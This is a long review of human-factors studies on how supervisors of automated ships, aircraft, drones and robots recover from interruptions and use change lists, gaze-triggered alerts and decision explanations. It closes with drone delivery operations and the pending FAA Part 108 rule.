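A later test, reported in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), gave better results. An interactive timeline made recovery from interruptions faster and more accurate for a mission commander overseeing a simulated team of drone operators.

### A ship that holds its own position

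The 2018 experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues tested change detection with and without an interruption. It simulated dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propellers and thrusters to hold a vessel in place, for example while it drills or supports divers. The operator has little to do until something fails, and then may have to take over quickly.

The participants were 22 students aged 18 to 28 with no experience of the job, because experienced operators were hard to recruit. Two experienced operators had checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each student monitored nine readings from one vessel, including wind strength, wave height, thruster power and distance from the intended position. At the end of each scenario an alarm sounded, and the student chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". The right choice depended on how many readings were beyond their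 limits and how many had behaved abnormally, and students could consult the rules for choosing throughout.

Every student did three scenarios in each of four conditions. In the interrupted scenarios, they spent about two minutes on a separate attention test before the alarm called them back. In the supported scenarios, an arrow appeared beside any reading that had risen or fallen by more than a set amount within five seconds. The arrow stayed on the screen even if the reading then settled.

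| | No interruption, no arrows | No interruption, arrows | Interruption, no arrows | Interruption, arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| Time to a correct response | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | 26.4 s | 23.9 s |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 49.6 | 52.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 64% | 64% | 59% | 65% |

The arrows brought accuracy after an interruption back to about the level of people who had watched throughout, a gain of roughly 13 correct decisions out of the 66 in each condition. Mental effort also fell significantly. (One sentence in the paper's conclusions states that participants who had the arrows found interruptions more demanding, but the measurements show the opposite.) The 2.5-second gain in speed is less certain, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the arrows could not make people slower.

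Even with arrows, interrupted students took about nine seconds longer than those who had watched without a break. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain this by the stages of recovery, saying that the arrows helped people find changes but did not remind them what they had been doing. Another, simpler explanation is that someone who has been watching the readings may have nearly reached a decision when the alarm sounds, whereas someone returning from another task still has to read all nine.

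When there was no interruption, the arrows gave no benefit. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows increased workload, and students complained that they were distracting and gave them more to attend to. But measured workload rose by only 3 points on a 150-point scale, and the paper reports no direct test of that increase. The drop in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent could also be due to chance. The arrows seem to have annoyed people who didn't need them and may have done some harm.

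These results come from a single vessel whose readings all fitted on one screen. A supervisor of four drones with nine readings each would have 36 to check, some perhaps on pages that weren't open, and would also have to decide which drone to look at first. A summary of changes might help more there, because there would be more to search, but there would also be more arrows.

### Constant support, or support after an absence

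Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest studying support that adapts to the operator's needs, which would avoid distracting an operator who is already attentive. Some evidence for this comes from Parasuraman and colleagues' 2009 experiment, in which participants supervised an aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. Software that recognised targets for them was either off, always on, or switched on only when they were detecting too few changes on the map. Both kinds of help improved change detection and reduced workload, but the help given only when needed had larger effects. The software took over part of another task instead of listing changes, so the result may not apply to change displays.

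*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) reports a less encouraging result. Its 62 students also defended a simulated ship, but had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive and launch missiles at them. One group had a change table modelled on CHEX, another had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and a third had no aid. After a 24-second interruption, students with the change table took 2.6 seconds to make their first action, compared with 2.1 seconds for those without an aid. The table also raised students' mental load, and those using it tended to destroy hostile aircraft later, though that difference wasn't quite significant.

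Students with the change table spent only about 4 per cent of the first three seconds after an interruption looking at it. Even so, they moved their eyes between parts of the screen less often than students with no aid, so the table seems to have changed how they worked. Hodgetts and colleagues interpret the reduced eye movement as possible attentional tunnelling. They suggest removing such aids just after an interruption, when workload is highest, and gradually bringing them back.

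That is almost the opposite of showing the changes when the supervisor returns, but the experiment gave a change table little chance to help. To keep the scenarios comparable, the researchers made sure no aircraft became hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds of it. The table also listed every change, important or not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a full table has drawbacks when people have several things to do, but weak evidence about a short list of important changes.

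In St. John and Smallman's tests of a display for mission supervisors, putting new messages straight onto the map worked better than making people open them, provided older messages were hidden. In 2006, they suggested that the clutter these messages add to the map might be worthwhile just after an interruption, when catching up is the main task, and that a list at the side might be better the rest of the time.

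None of these experiments compared showing a change list constantly with showing the same list only after an absence. The results so far favour recording changes all the time and showing a short selection when the supervisor comes back. If the display is busy enough, it may be worth keeping a list at the side permanently, since people missed nearly a third of the changes that happened while they were watching the naval map. For a team of drones, the system could track the supervisor's absence from each drone separately. When the supervisor opened drone 3's video, the screen would show only what had changed on drone 3 since they last looked at it.

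### Changes that the list leaves out

A change list covers only the variables someone chose to track. The naval software CHEX, for example, logged aircraft that sped up, descended, turned towards the ship, left an air lane, crossed from land to sea, came within a set distance or newly appeared. If one unknown aircraft slowed down so that another could join it in formation, CHEX would have logged nothing, although a naval officer might want to know.

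Suppose the search supervisor's list tracks each drone's strip number, altitude, battery, radio link and possible boats. Between 11:00 and 11:02, while the supervisor is busy with drone 1, drone 3 films two people walking out of the trees onto a beach and waving their lifejackets. When the supervisor returns, the list has three new entries: drone 2 has started strip 9, drone 4's battery has fallen below half, and drone 3 has started strip 8. These entries are correct, but the list omits the people on the beach because it doesn't track people.

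A replay of drone 3's video would show the two people, an advantage over the list. But if they were in view for ten seconds, they would appear for only half a second at 20 times normal speed. A few still pictures from each camera, placed beside the list, might be a better compromise, though none of these experiments tested that. Software that describes video in words could now add changes to the list that no designer had specified, but it would still have to select which ones to mention.

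A list can also miss changes in the variables it tracks. Suppose the ship's software shows an arrow when the wind strengthens by 3 metres per second within five seconds. A wind that rises by 1 metre per second every ten seconds would go from 8 to 20 metres per second during a two-minute absence, passing the simulation's limit of 15, without producing an arrow. The software would detect this rise if it compared each reading with its value when the operator left.

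Some serious problems involve no recent change. In an example from van der Kleij and colleagues, wave height and roll were beyond their limits but had stayed steady throughout the scenario, so neither had an arrow. The only arrow marked a change in the vessel's distance from its intended position. Under the task's rules, that change alone called for "Monitor", the mildest response after "OK", but the three readings together called for "Detach", the most drastic of the six responses.

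## Alerts that depend on what the supervisor is doing

A list of changes helps a supervisor who has returned to drone 3, but something has to prompt that return. An alert triggered by the supervisor's own behavior, such as not looking at drone 3's video for two minutes, could do this.

### Chimes during four hours with little to do

In 2010, C. S. Hart at MIT studied people who supervised several simulated vehicles and had little to do. The second-best performer was distracted about 45 per cent of the time but returned to the screen in a regular cycle, and did about as well as the best performer, who was distracted only 10 per cent of the time. In 2012, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to produce the same cycle in other people by playing sounds (*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*).

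Nine MIT students each supervised four simulated vehicles searching for targets, in two four-hour sessions on different days. Each session contained only six targets and required about five minutes of work. The students could read, eat, talk and use laptops, but they had to wear wireless headphones. In one session the headphones played a doorbell-like chime at a rate that rose and fell in a pattern set beforehand. The other session had no chimes, and the order of the sessions varied between students.

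Two researchers then classified the students' behavior from video. On average, students gave the screen their full attention 64 per cent of the time and were distracted 12 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they watched while doing something else, such as eating. These proportions were nearly the same with and without chimes. Scores were somewhat lower with chimes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some students found it confusing to hear a reminder to pay attention when they were already working.

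The chimes may have helped the student who paid least attention in that session. He was distracted 31 per cent of the time, and he paid more attention when the chimes were more frequent. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that chimes can be useful for people who are easily distracted, but this is weak evidence. His score was above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, but it was lower with chimes than without. And if the researchers tested the nine students separately at the 5 per cent level, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one significant correlation even if the chimes did nothing.

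There was also little distraction for the chimes to correct in the 2012 experiment, whereas participants in Hart's study had been distracted 44 per cent of the time. The 2012 students were less prone to boredom than most people, according to a questionnaire, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. Because the chimes followed a fixed schedule, they interrupted attentive students as often as distracted ones. To avoid this, a system needs some measure of what each person is attending to.

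### How an eye tracker can trigger an alert

People who work with automation have to monitor it and adapt to it. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a proposal for the automation to also monitor a person's situation awareness and adapt to it. Most attempts use an eye tracker. Its cameras estimate where on the screen a person is looking, typically 30 to 60 times a second. Software picks out fixations, the moments when the eyes are still enough to take in information, and records which part of the screen each one falls on.

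The software then has to decide whether an unseen part of the screen matters. In the early 2020s, Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, did this by comparing what a pilot last saw with what was now true:

1. When the pilot fixates on an instrument, the software stores the value it is showing.
2. The software keeps calculating the difference, *d*, between that stored value and the current one.
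3. It converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1, using a constant *c* for the size of change that the designer considers large: score = 1 − *e*^(−|*d*|/*c*)
4. If the score stays above 0.6 for a set time, a computer voice names the instrument, for example "altitude".
5. When the pilot looks at the instrument, the software stores the new value and the score returns to zero.

For altitude, *c* was 200 feet and the set time was two seconds, so the voice alert played after the altitude had differed for two seconds by more than about 183 feet from the last value the pilot saw.

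Ten pilots flew a simulated jet for half an hour without the alerts and then for half an hour with them. Simulated gusts kept disturbing their altitude or speed. With the alerts, pilots held their speed significantly more accurately and took an average of 3.2 seconds to notice a new message, compared with 7.9 seconds without them. Much of the reduction in average time came from preventing a few very long delays. But all ten pilots had the alerts in the second session, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

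The pilots also followed their route slightly less accurately with alerts, though this could be chance. The software didn't check whether anything was wrong, so it sometimes announced a change that was well within limits. Pilots lost trust after a few such alerts, and the voice made busy pilots more stressed.

A less intrusive way to draw the supervisor's attention is to highlight part of the screen. In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues built such a system for a simulated cockpit with several tasks. If a task needs action and the user neither acts nor looks at it within a grace period, the software outlines the task or draws an arrow to it from where the user is looking. It shows only one highlight at a time, so that highlights don't compete, and removes it once the user looks at the task.

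Durant and colleagues tested the system only on simulated users. Their results suggest that a highlight can do harm if it leads someone to abandon a task partway through. A search supervisor who was about to reject drone 1's possible boat sighting might do better to finish that decision before looking at drone 3.

### Gaze-triggered cues for people overseeing drones

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, January 2026) reports a test of gaze-triggered cues in a simulated military command centre. Twenty-five students, most with military training, each protected a convoy crossing hostile territory. Three drones scanned the area for missiles, and an air strike team destroyed the threats they found. Participants could stop or reroute their convoy, reassign drones, and help identify a threat if a drone took more than 30 seconds to do so.

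This task is similar to supervising several vehicles, but not the same, because each drone had its own computer-simulated operator. The participant acted as a commander overseeing a team, and much of the work concerned the convoy. Still, participants had to divide their attention between several screens and notice when a drone was lost, which makes the task more relevant to the search for the missing boat than a cockpit task is.

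The software responded to a list of critical events, such as the loss of a drone or the convoy entering a missile's range. If the participant didn't look at the relevant part of the main map display within three seconds, a message, a change of colour or a blinking box appeared there. Each participant did one session with these cues and one without. Scores depended mainly on damage to the convoy, but also on the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes.

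Scores were significantly higher with the cues (*p* = .013). People who had the cues in their second session did much better with them, but people who had them first did about equally well in both sessions. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues help most once someone knows the task. The same pattern could also appear if practice and the cues each raised scores by a similar amount. The two gains would then cancel out for people who had the cues first and add together for people who had them second, so the cues would account for about half of the latter group's improvement.

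It is less clear how the cues helped, since 88 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues treat this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and may have worked unconsciously. But participants didn't look at the message area more often when they had cues, and they weren't significantly faster to make their first decision after an interruption. The scores are moderately good evidence that the cues helped, but the eye-tracking data don't show that they helped by drawing participants' gaze.

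Two experiments came closer to the search supervisor's job:

- Fortmann and Mengeringhausen (2014), in *Development and Evaluation of an Assistant System to Aid Monitoring Behavior*, used cues on the screen to guide someone supervising several highly automated drones. According to Schwerd and Schulte, the cues helped people detect drone malfunctions and intruders sooner.
- Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, gave 30 volunteers six drones each. Their software used the person's gaze and each drone's remaining time to mark which drone to attend to next. Volunteers completed 97.3 per cent of 170 short tasks, compared with 95.4 per cent on an ordinary display, or about three more tasks. The new display also showed remaining time more clearly, so the gaze data may deserve little of the credit.

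### What draws people's eyes to a robot

Attune, Zhou's tool for recording and explaining gaze, is meant to help designers eventually adapt displays or robots to each supervisor. It does not send alerts. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had three cameras, so the screen showed six views.

Afterwards, Attune replayed moments when the person's gaze moved from one view to another. The person labelled why they left the first view and went to the second, whether the shift was deliberate or a reaction, and how clearly they remembered it. A language model grouped these explanations into patterns for the person to correct. One participant couldn't tell whether the replay helped with remembering or "makes me fake remember", so the labels are better treated as plausible explanations than as records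 of what the person was thinking.

Most participants shifted their gaze to a robot more often when it was handling objects or carrying out a specific action, and less often when it was driving or idle, than the time it spent on those activities would predict. A stuck robot may be the one that most needs a supervisor, but one participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck, and paying attention again when it seemed to have found a new object.

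Some participants concentrated on a few views, while others looked at most of them. Their agreement about which actions drew attention was 0.24 overall, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and between 0.54 and 0.70 among people who watched the same setting. The differences between people may not be lasting traits, because each person saw a different pair of recordings. Participants also had to talk aloud to the robots, and some talked much more than others.

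A fixed two-minute rule would therefore interrupt some supervisors constantly and others hardly at all. Giving each supervisor a personal limit based on their habits might reduce annoyance, but it would allow the longest gaps to the supervisors who neglect a feed the most. It would be safer to base the limit on how much could go wrong on that feed, and to use the supervisor's habits to choose how and when to prompt them. One advantage of a fixed rule is that it would send supervisors to robots that are just driving along, which they tend to neglect. Drone 3 was just flying along its strip when it passed the smoke.

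### A rule that needs no judgement by the vehicle

The gaze-triggered systems in these experiments depended on events or values the software already tracked, so none would have sent the supervisor to the smoke, which no program had registered. A rule based only on the time since the supervisor last looked could send them there, even after drone 3's detector had discarded the smoke and an anomaly monitor had classified it as normal.

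This rule may not need an eye tracker either. The search supervisor has one video window, so the software can record which drone's camera the window is showing. Eye tracking matters more when many feeds are open at once.

The difficulty is that the supervisor has to look at the right moment. Suppose the smoke stays in view for 40 seconds, each look takes five seconds, and the supervisor looks only when prompted.

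| Time between looks at each drone | Supervisor's time used, 4 drones | Supervisor's time used, 12 drones | Chance that the smoke is in view when a look begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 minutes | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 7% | 20% | 13% |

With a two-minute rule, the supervisor would look at the wrong time in two cases out of three. Looking more often would catch more but would soon use up the time automation was supposed to save. A better solution would be to send the prompt with a still from every 30 seconds of the unseen video, so that at least one would show the smoke. The supervisor would have four or five pictures to check and might still overlook the smoke.

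### Looking without noticing

Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, showed how much people can miss on a screen they are watching. They asked 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored security cameras, and 87 civilians who did not, to watch footage of an alley and describe anything suspicious aloud. A woman walked into view for nine seconds while four other people argued, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle. Some participants were shown a version in which she left a suspicious package on the ground, and others a version in which she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

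Two-thirds of the participants did not notice her. They missed the pirate 79 per cent of the time and the package 55 per cent, although an abandoned package was the sort of thing they should have reported. Experience with security cameras did not help. In a pilot test, by contrast, all 20 people who knew what to look for saw it.

If supervisors noticed the smoke as often as these participants noticed the package, the two-minute rule's chance of success would fall from 33 to about 15 per cent. That may be too pessimistic, because the alley contained a fight and a theft, while drone 3's video might contain only water and an island. But a supervisor searching for a boat could overlook smoke. A prompt to "check for people, smoke or wreckage" would probably work better than a prompt to "check drone 3", though only for the things listed.

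Even a supervisor who sees the right object may not act on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes drivers who see a hazard but wrongly expect the car to deal with it. In its experiments, 106 drivers used highly automated cars on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Despite explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking straight at it, so an eye tracker would have classified them as attentive.

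*Six ways of failing to see* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several failures that people commonly call looking without seeing. The timer would restart after any of these failures.

A system can check what a supervisor knows by asking. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) told five military helicopter pilots to look at a named drone on a map and timed how long their eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.67 seconds with seven, but the differences were not statistically significant. Pilots who had lost track of a drone often looked first at one they had used recently. Each such question interrupts the supervisor, and a supervisor who knows where a drone is may not know what it has filmed.

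### Annoyance and surveillance

Nearly every time a two-minute timer prompted the supervisor to look, the picture would show empty water. These prompts could weaken people's responses as false alarms do, even though they aren't strictly false alarms, since they don't signal a problem. Restarting the timer whenever the supervisor looked unprompted would at least avoid interrupting people who were already watching, as the MIT chimes did.

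*Designing a visual cue invocation scheme to aid monitoring behavior* (Fortmann and Boll, 2014) reports that the look and feel of cues strongly affected whether people accepted them. *Expert-based Design and Evaluation of an Ambient Light Display* (Fortmann, Müller and colleagues, 2015) describes a gentler option, a light display at the edge of a drone supervisor's vision that shows how well they are monitoring. A subtle signal is easier to tolerate but also easier to miss, so it could fail when the supervisor is absorbed in another drone.

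Supervisors may also adapt to such prompts by waiting for the timer instead of checking drones unprompted, or by glancing at each feed just long enough to restart the timer. Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that nobody knows how trained operators would adapt, because most experiments, including theirs, tested people who didn't know how the alerts worked.

Gaze data that shows when a supervisor last looked at drone 3 can also show how often the supervisor looked away. An employer could use the data to rank or discipline supervisors, who would then have another reason to glance at feeds without studying them. Participants in Zhou's experiment raised privacy concerns, and Zhou warns that companies could reuse gaze profiles for workplace surveillance. The paper recommends limiting access to the data and deleting it after the session in which a system learns a person's habits.

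A timer needs much less data than a gaze profile. It needs only the time of the last look at each feed and can discard everything else, including video of the supervisor's face. But investigators might want more data after an accident, as they did in Tempe. Deleting gaze data protects supervisors from their employer, but it can remove evidence that the employer gave them a job nobody could do well.

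## Delivery drones and air taxis supervised several to a pilot

Drone delivery companies already give each pilot several aircraft to watch. The drones fly themselves, and the pilot supervises them. How well this works depends partly on whether the pilot learns of a hazard from the aircraft's sensors, from an outside source such as a weather report, or by noticing it unprompted.

### Up to ten drones over Dallas

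Flytrex delivers small cargo by drone to homes and businesses in the Dallas area. MIT Technology Review profiled one of its pilots, Trevor Wischnewsky, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the profile, he watches up to ten drones at the busiest times, all within a three-mile radius. He follows the deliveries from an operations centre, using GPS, lasers and other sensors, and is there to step in if something goes wrong. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold a drone certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and to take a several-week course so that they can take over a drone if necessary.

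Wing, Amazon and Zipline deliver by drone over Dallas. Their drones share positions in real time through a traffic-management network, which helps them avoid one another beyond the pilot's sight. The network is an outside source of position data, and its coverage depends on who takes part. A hobbyist's drone that sends nothing to the network would go unnoticed unless another sensor detected it.

Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and Wischnewsky intervened and brought it back safely. Newsroom America doesn't say whether he learned of the wind from the drone, from a weather station or by noticing how the drone was moving. If the drone reports the wind, he can be watching another delivery when it picks up, but if he has to notice it himself, each drone he adds makes him less likely to catch it.

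Weather also tends to affect neighbouring drones at the same time. Ten drones within three miles of one operations centre could all meet the same gust front within minutes, so the average rate at which one drone needs help would understate the pilot's peak workload. Wing's pilots can handle such peaks with a command that applies to the whole fleet.

### Wing's pilots with up to 96 drones

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, on the company's own simulator. The researchers, from Oregon State University, worked with Wing. Each pilot supervised two simulated hours of deliveries around Dallas, the first with about 30 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96.

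The drones received their orders, made their deliveries and returned without help. The pilot's main control was to pause the system, which stops new departures but lets drones already in the air finish their trips. The researchers left out the command to land drones immediately, which pilots very rarely use.

Two monitors showed Wing's map of its drones, a map of crewed aircraft, a weather report and a chat window. The positions of crewed aircraft came from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their locations. In each hour, routine periods alternated with three events: one crewed aircraft nearby, then two, and finally bad weather. Pilots had to decide whether a crewed aircraft was low and close enough to justify a pause. By design, none of the aircraft encounters justified one, but the weather did.

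The workload estimate was a score from 0 to 100, based on recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, eye movements and muscle activity. Scores of 60 or more indicated overload, and scores below 20 indicated too little to do.

| | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 to 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by a computer model | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from the sensors | 29 | 29 |
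| Workload as pilots rated it, on the same scale | 21 to 24 | 18 |
| Correct answers to awareness questions | 93% | 96% |

The predictions came from a standard modelling tool that normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra vehicle. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for drones that need only watching, because people can scan a larger group without spending proportionally longer on it. They used a logarithm instead:

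workload = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*)

*n* is the number of drones, *a* is the workload of watching one, and *r*, set at 0.5, controls how fast workload grows. By this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 increases workload by only about 17 per cent. The model still predicted overload in both hours, with workload at roughly three times the level the sensors indicated. The measured level didn't rise at all.

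The pilots in Adams and colleagues' test could watch 76 drones without strain. The paper says these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse, but every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload. Several pilots said the start of the first hour felt harder because they didn't know what to expect.

A bigger limitation is that each hour had the same three events however many drones were flying, and no drone broke down or signaled for help. Interaction time per drone, as used in the fan-out formula, was therefore close to zero, so adding drones required almost no extra attention from the pilot. For illustration, suppose each drone needed one minute of attention for every 50 minutes in the air. Thirty drones would then take up 36 minutes of the pilot's hour, and 76 drones would need 91 minutes. The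 test therefore supports large fleets only if individual drones hardly ever need a person.

### The weather change that pilots were slow to act on

The weather event gave less reassuring results. About 52 minutes into each hour, the researchers replaced the airport weather report. In the first hour, the reported wind rose from 12 knots to 22 ("16012KT" became "17022KT" in aviation's coded format), strong enough that the pilot should have paused deliveries. The researchers don't mention any sound or highlight to mark the change.

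Four of the six pilots had not paused the system more than two minutes after the change, and three still had not after more than five minutes. Adams and colleagues think these pilots probably hadn't noticed the change. At the last check in the second hour, only one pilot again responded late or wrongly in this way. The researchers attribute this improvement to learning.

This problem does not show in the high awareness scores. Pilots answered three questions in each ten-minute period, or 18 an hour. One asked which crewed aircraft in the outer part of the map was the most erratic, and in routine periods any aircraft on the display counted as a correct answer. The other two asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes. "No" was correct in every period except the last, when it was correct only if the pilot had already paused. A pilot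 who overlooked the weather but answered everything else correctly would still score 16 out of 18, or 89 per cent.

The first two pilots weren't told in advance when the weather report would change. The rest knew to expect a new report between 35 and 55 minutes into the hour. Adams and colleagues say the briefings affected the results. Since four pilots were late, at least two of them must have known roughly when to look.

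Of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays, they spent 71 per cent on the map of crewed aircraft, 24 per cent on Wing's own display and 5 per cent on the weather. The job required this because the main hazards in this test came from outside sources, and the pilot had to connect them with the drones. Even a perfect report from every drone about its own delivery wouldn't have helped with the wind forecast for the area or with an aircraft several miles away.

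A condition-based alert would suit this gap well because the weather report has a fixed format. Software could read the wind speed, compare it with the operating limit and alert the pilot within seconds. Wing may already use a similar alert. The researchers couldn't change live weather data, so they showed pilots a slide in place of their usual weather tools. The delays therefore show how pilots treat an unmarked text report and may not reflect an ordinary shift at Wing.

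Fleet size didn't affect workload, but a late response can do more damage with a larger fleet. Suppose each flight lasts ten minutes. A fleet that keeps 30 drones in the air launches three a minute, and one that keeps 90 in the air launches nine. If the pilot takes five minutes to notice the wind with either fleet, the smaller one sends 15 more drones into it and the larger one sends 45.

In the second hour, the pilots rated their workload just low enough to count as having too little to do, even though that hour contained three events. A real shift is longer and probably has fewer events, so pilots are more likely to lose vigilance than to be overloaded. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to cause more difficulty, such as the size and geographic variety of the area.

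### Three air taxis and an air traffic controller

Aircraft large enough to carry passengers are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, finished a simulation in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the researchers linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a nearby NASA air traffic simulator. The aircraft followed fixed routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic and under instrument flight rules, which allow aircraft to fly by instruments under a controller's direction.

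The supervisors spoke directly to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures. A controller can tell a supervisor about traffic that an aircraft's own sensors have missed, a source of information the Wing pilots didn't have in their test. But these conversations take time for each aircraft. A controller may call about one aircraft while the supervisor is dealing with another, and the supervisor has to remember which of the three the instruction is for. Unlike a driverless car, which can often stop and wait for remote assistance, an aircraft on an instrument route has to keep flying while its supervisor finishes another conversation.

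NASA and Wisk measured how quickly supervisors responded to calls, how long tasks were delayed, what supervisors knew of the situation and how hard they felt they were working. Response times and delays could show whether three aircraft compete for one person's attention. Ryan's announcement doesn't describe the simulated emergencies or the alerts on the supervisor's display. It also reports no results, so it doesn't show how well one supervisor managed three aircraft.

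It also leaves open how the supervisor would learn of a hazard in an emergency. An aircraft with a failing motor could report the fault from its own sensors. The supervisor would more likely hear about a closed runway from the controller. If an aircraft misread its instruments and reported no fault, the supervisor would have to notice that its behaviour didn't match the report, while also watching two other aircraft.

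### US rules in December 2026

Since 2016, Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, has required a waiver for one person to pilot more than one drone at a time. The FAA has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was close but had not appeared by 3 December 2026. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and a 2024 law gave it 16 months from that date to finish the rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. The White House's regulatory review office had been examining the final version since 10 July.

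The proposal would cover package delivery, farming, surveying and other uses. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access, and operators would need approval for the area where they fly. The Department of Transportation says the rule would also cover outside companies that provide services such as traffic management, which pilots like Wischnewsky already depend on.

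The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would also change the supervisor's job. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator would oversee each operation, and that neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. Coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025). The FAA explains in the proposal's preamble that drone companies rely more and more on technology, and less on human intervention, to keep flights safe (quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained*, 2025).

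Industry groups objected that this approach effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot. Losing manual control may matter less than it seems for a supervisor of many drones. In the 2024 test, Wing's pilots had only a pause command, and those who used it late needed information about the wind rather than manual control. Manual control is more useful to someone with a few drones and time to take one over, and Flytrex still trains its pilots to do so.

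DLA Piper also notes that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and that drone associations wanted a clearer way for companies with existing waivers to move to the new rule.

The pending rule's most important provisions for managing a supervisor's attention would be any limit on aircraft per person and any requirements for alerts or displays. Ryan's account of the rule focuses on right of way and mentions neither, so operators will have to check the final text.

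Under the right-of-way provisions, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone, with exceptions around airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. An aircraft that isn't broadcasting wouldn't appear on an ADS-B map like the one Wing's pilots watched for most of their shift, so the supervisor would have no reason to pause.

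The other pilot might not know about the drone either. Holland & Knight says the proposal would restrict drones from transmitting on ADS-B, and would require them to carry lights and broadcast a separate identification signal. A pilot in a small aeroplane could therefore have a duty to avoid a drone that doesn't show on an ordinary ADS-B receiver. The rule would settle which aircraft should give way, but somebody would still have to detect the other aircraft first. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on these provisions in its notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

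### How much to explain about each drone

Designers have to decide how much information the automation should give supervisors who will rely on it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this with a display for four search drones. The drones in their scenarios changed course or speed by themselves. For example, a drone that detected mist flew lower and slower to keep its pictures clear.

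The first version put a detailed box on the screen for each such decision. In a trial with 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The revised version put a short label beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response, and added the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was low. Drone 3's label would have read "smoke detected, steering round it", which would have explained the kink in its track.

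The researchers then showed 90-second videos of missions to 78 online workers, who each saw one, and to seven people with drone experience, who saw all five. They paused each video after a drone's explanation had appeared and asked what was going on. When two drones acted at the same time, 64 per cent of the online workers who saw only the short labels understood both actions, compared with 48 per cent of those who also saw the detailed boxes. With 78 people spread over five videos, a few individuals could account for this gap, but it is consistent with the students' experience and with participants' complaints that everything happened too fast.

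On average, people could correctly report about four details, no matter how many events there were. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore advise designers to limit explanations to four critical pieces of information. They also recommend giving priority to explanations of actions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission, and accept that the supervisor may then be unaware of some other actions.

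Ranking is sensible, but the number four deserves caution. It is how many details untrained people remembered after watching a crowded screen for a minute and a half. They might not remember all four if the screen showed only four, and a trained supervisor might have a different limit. A supervisor can also look at a display again, so memory isn't always the constraint.

A more serious weakness of using a drone's confidence to decide what to explain is that a confident drone can be wrong. In one video, the display gave only short labels because both drones were confident, but one of the drones had reported mist that wasn't there. The display left out the detailed box, which contained pictures the supervisor could have used to check that claim.

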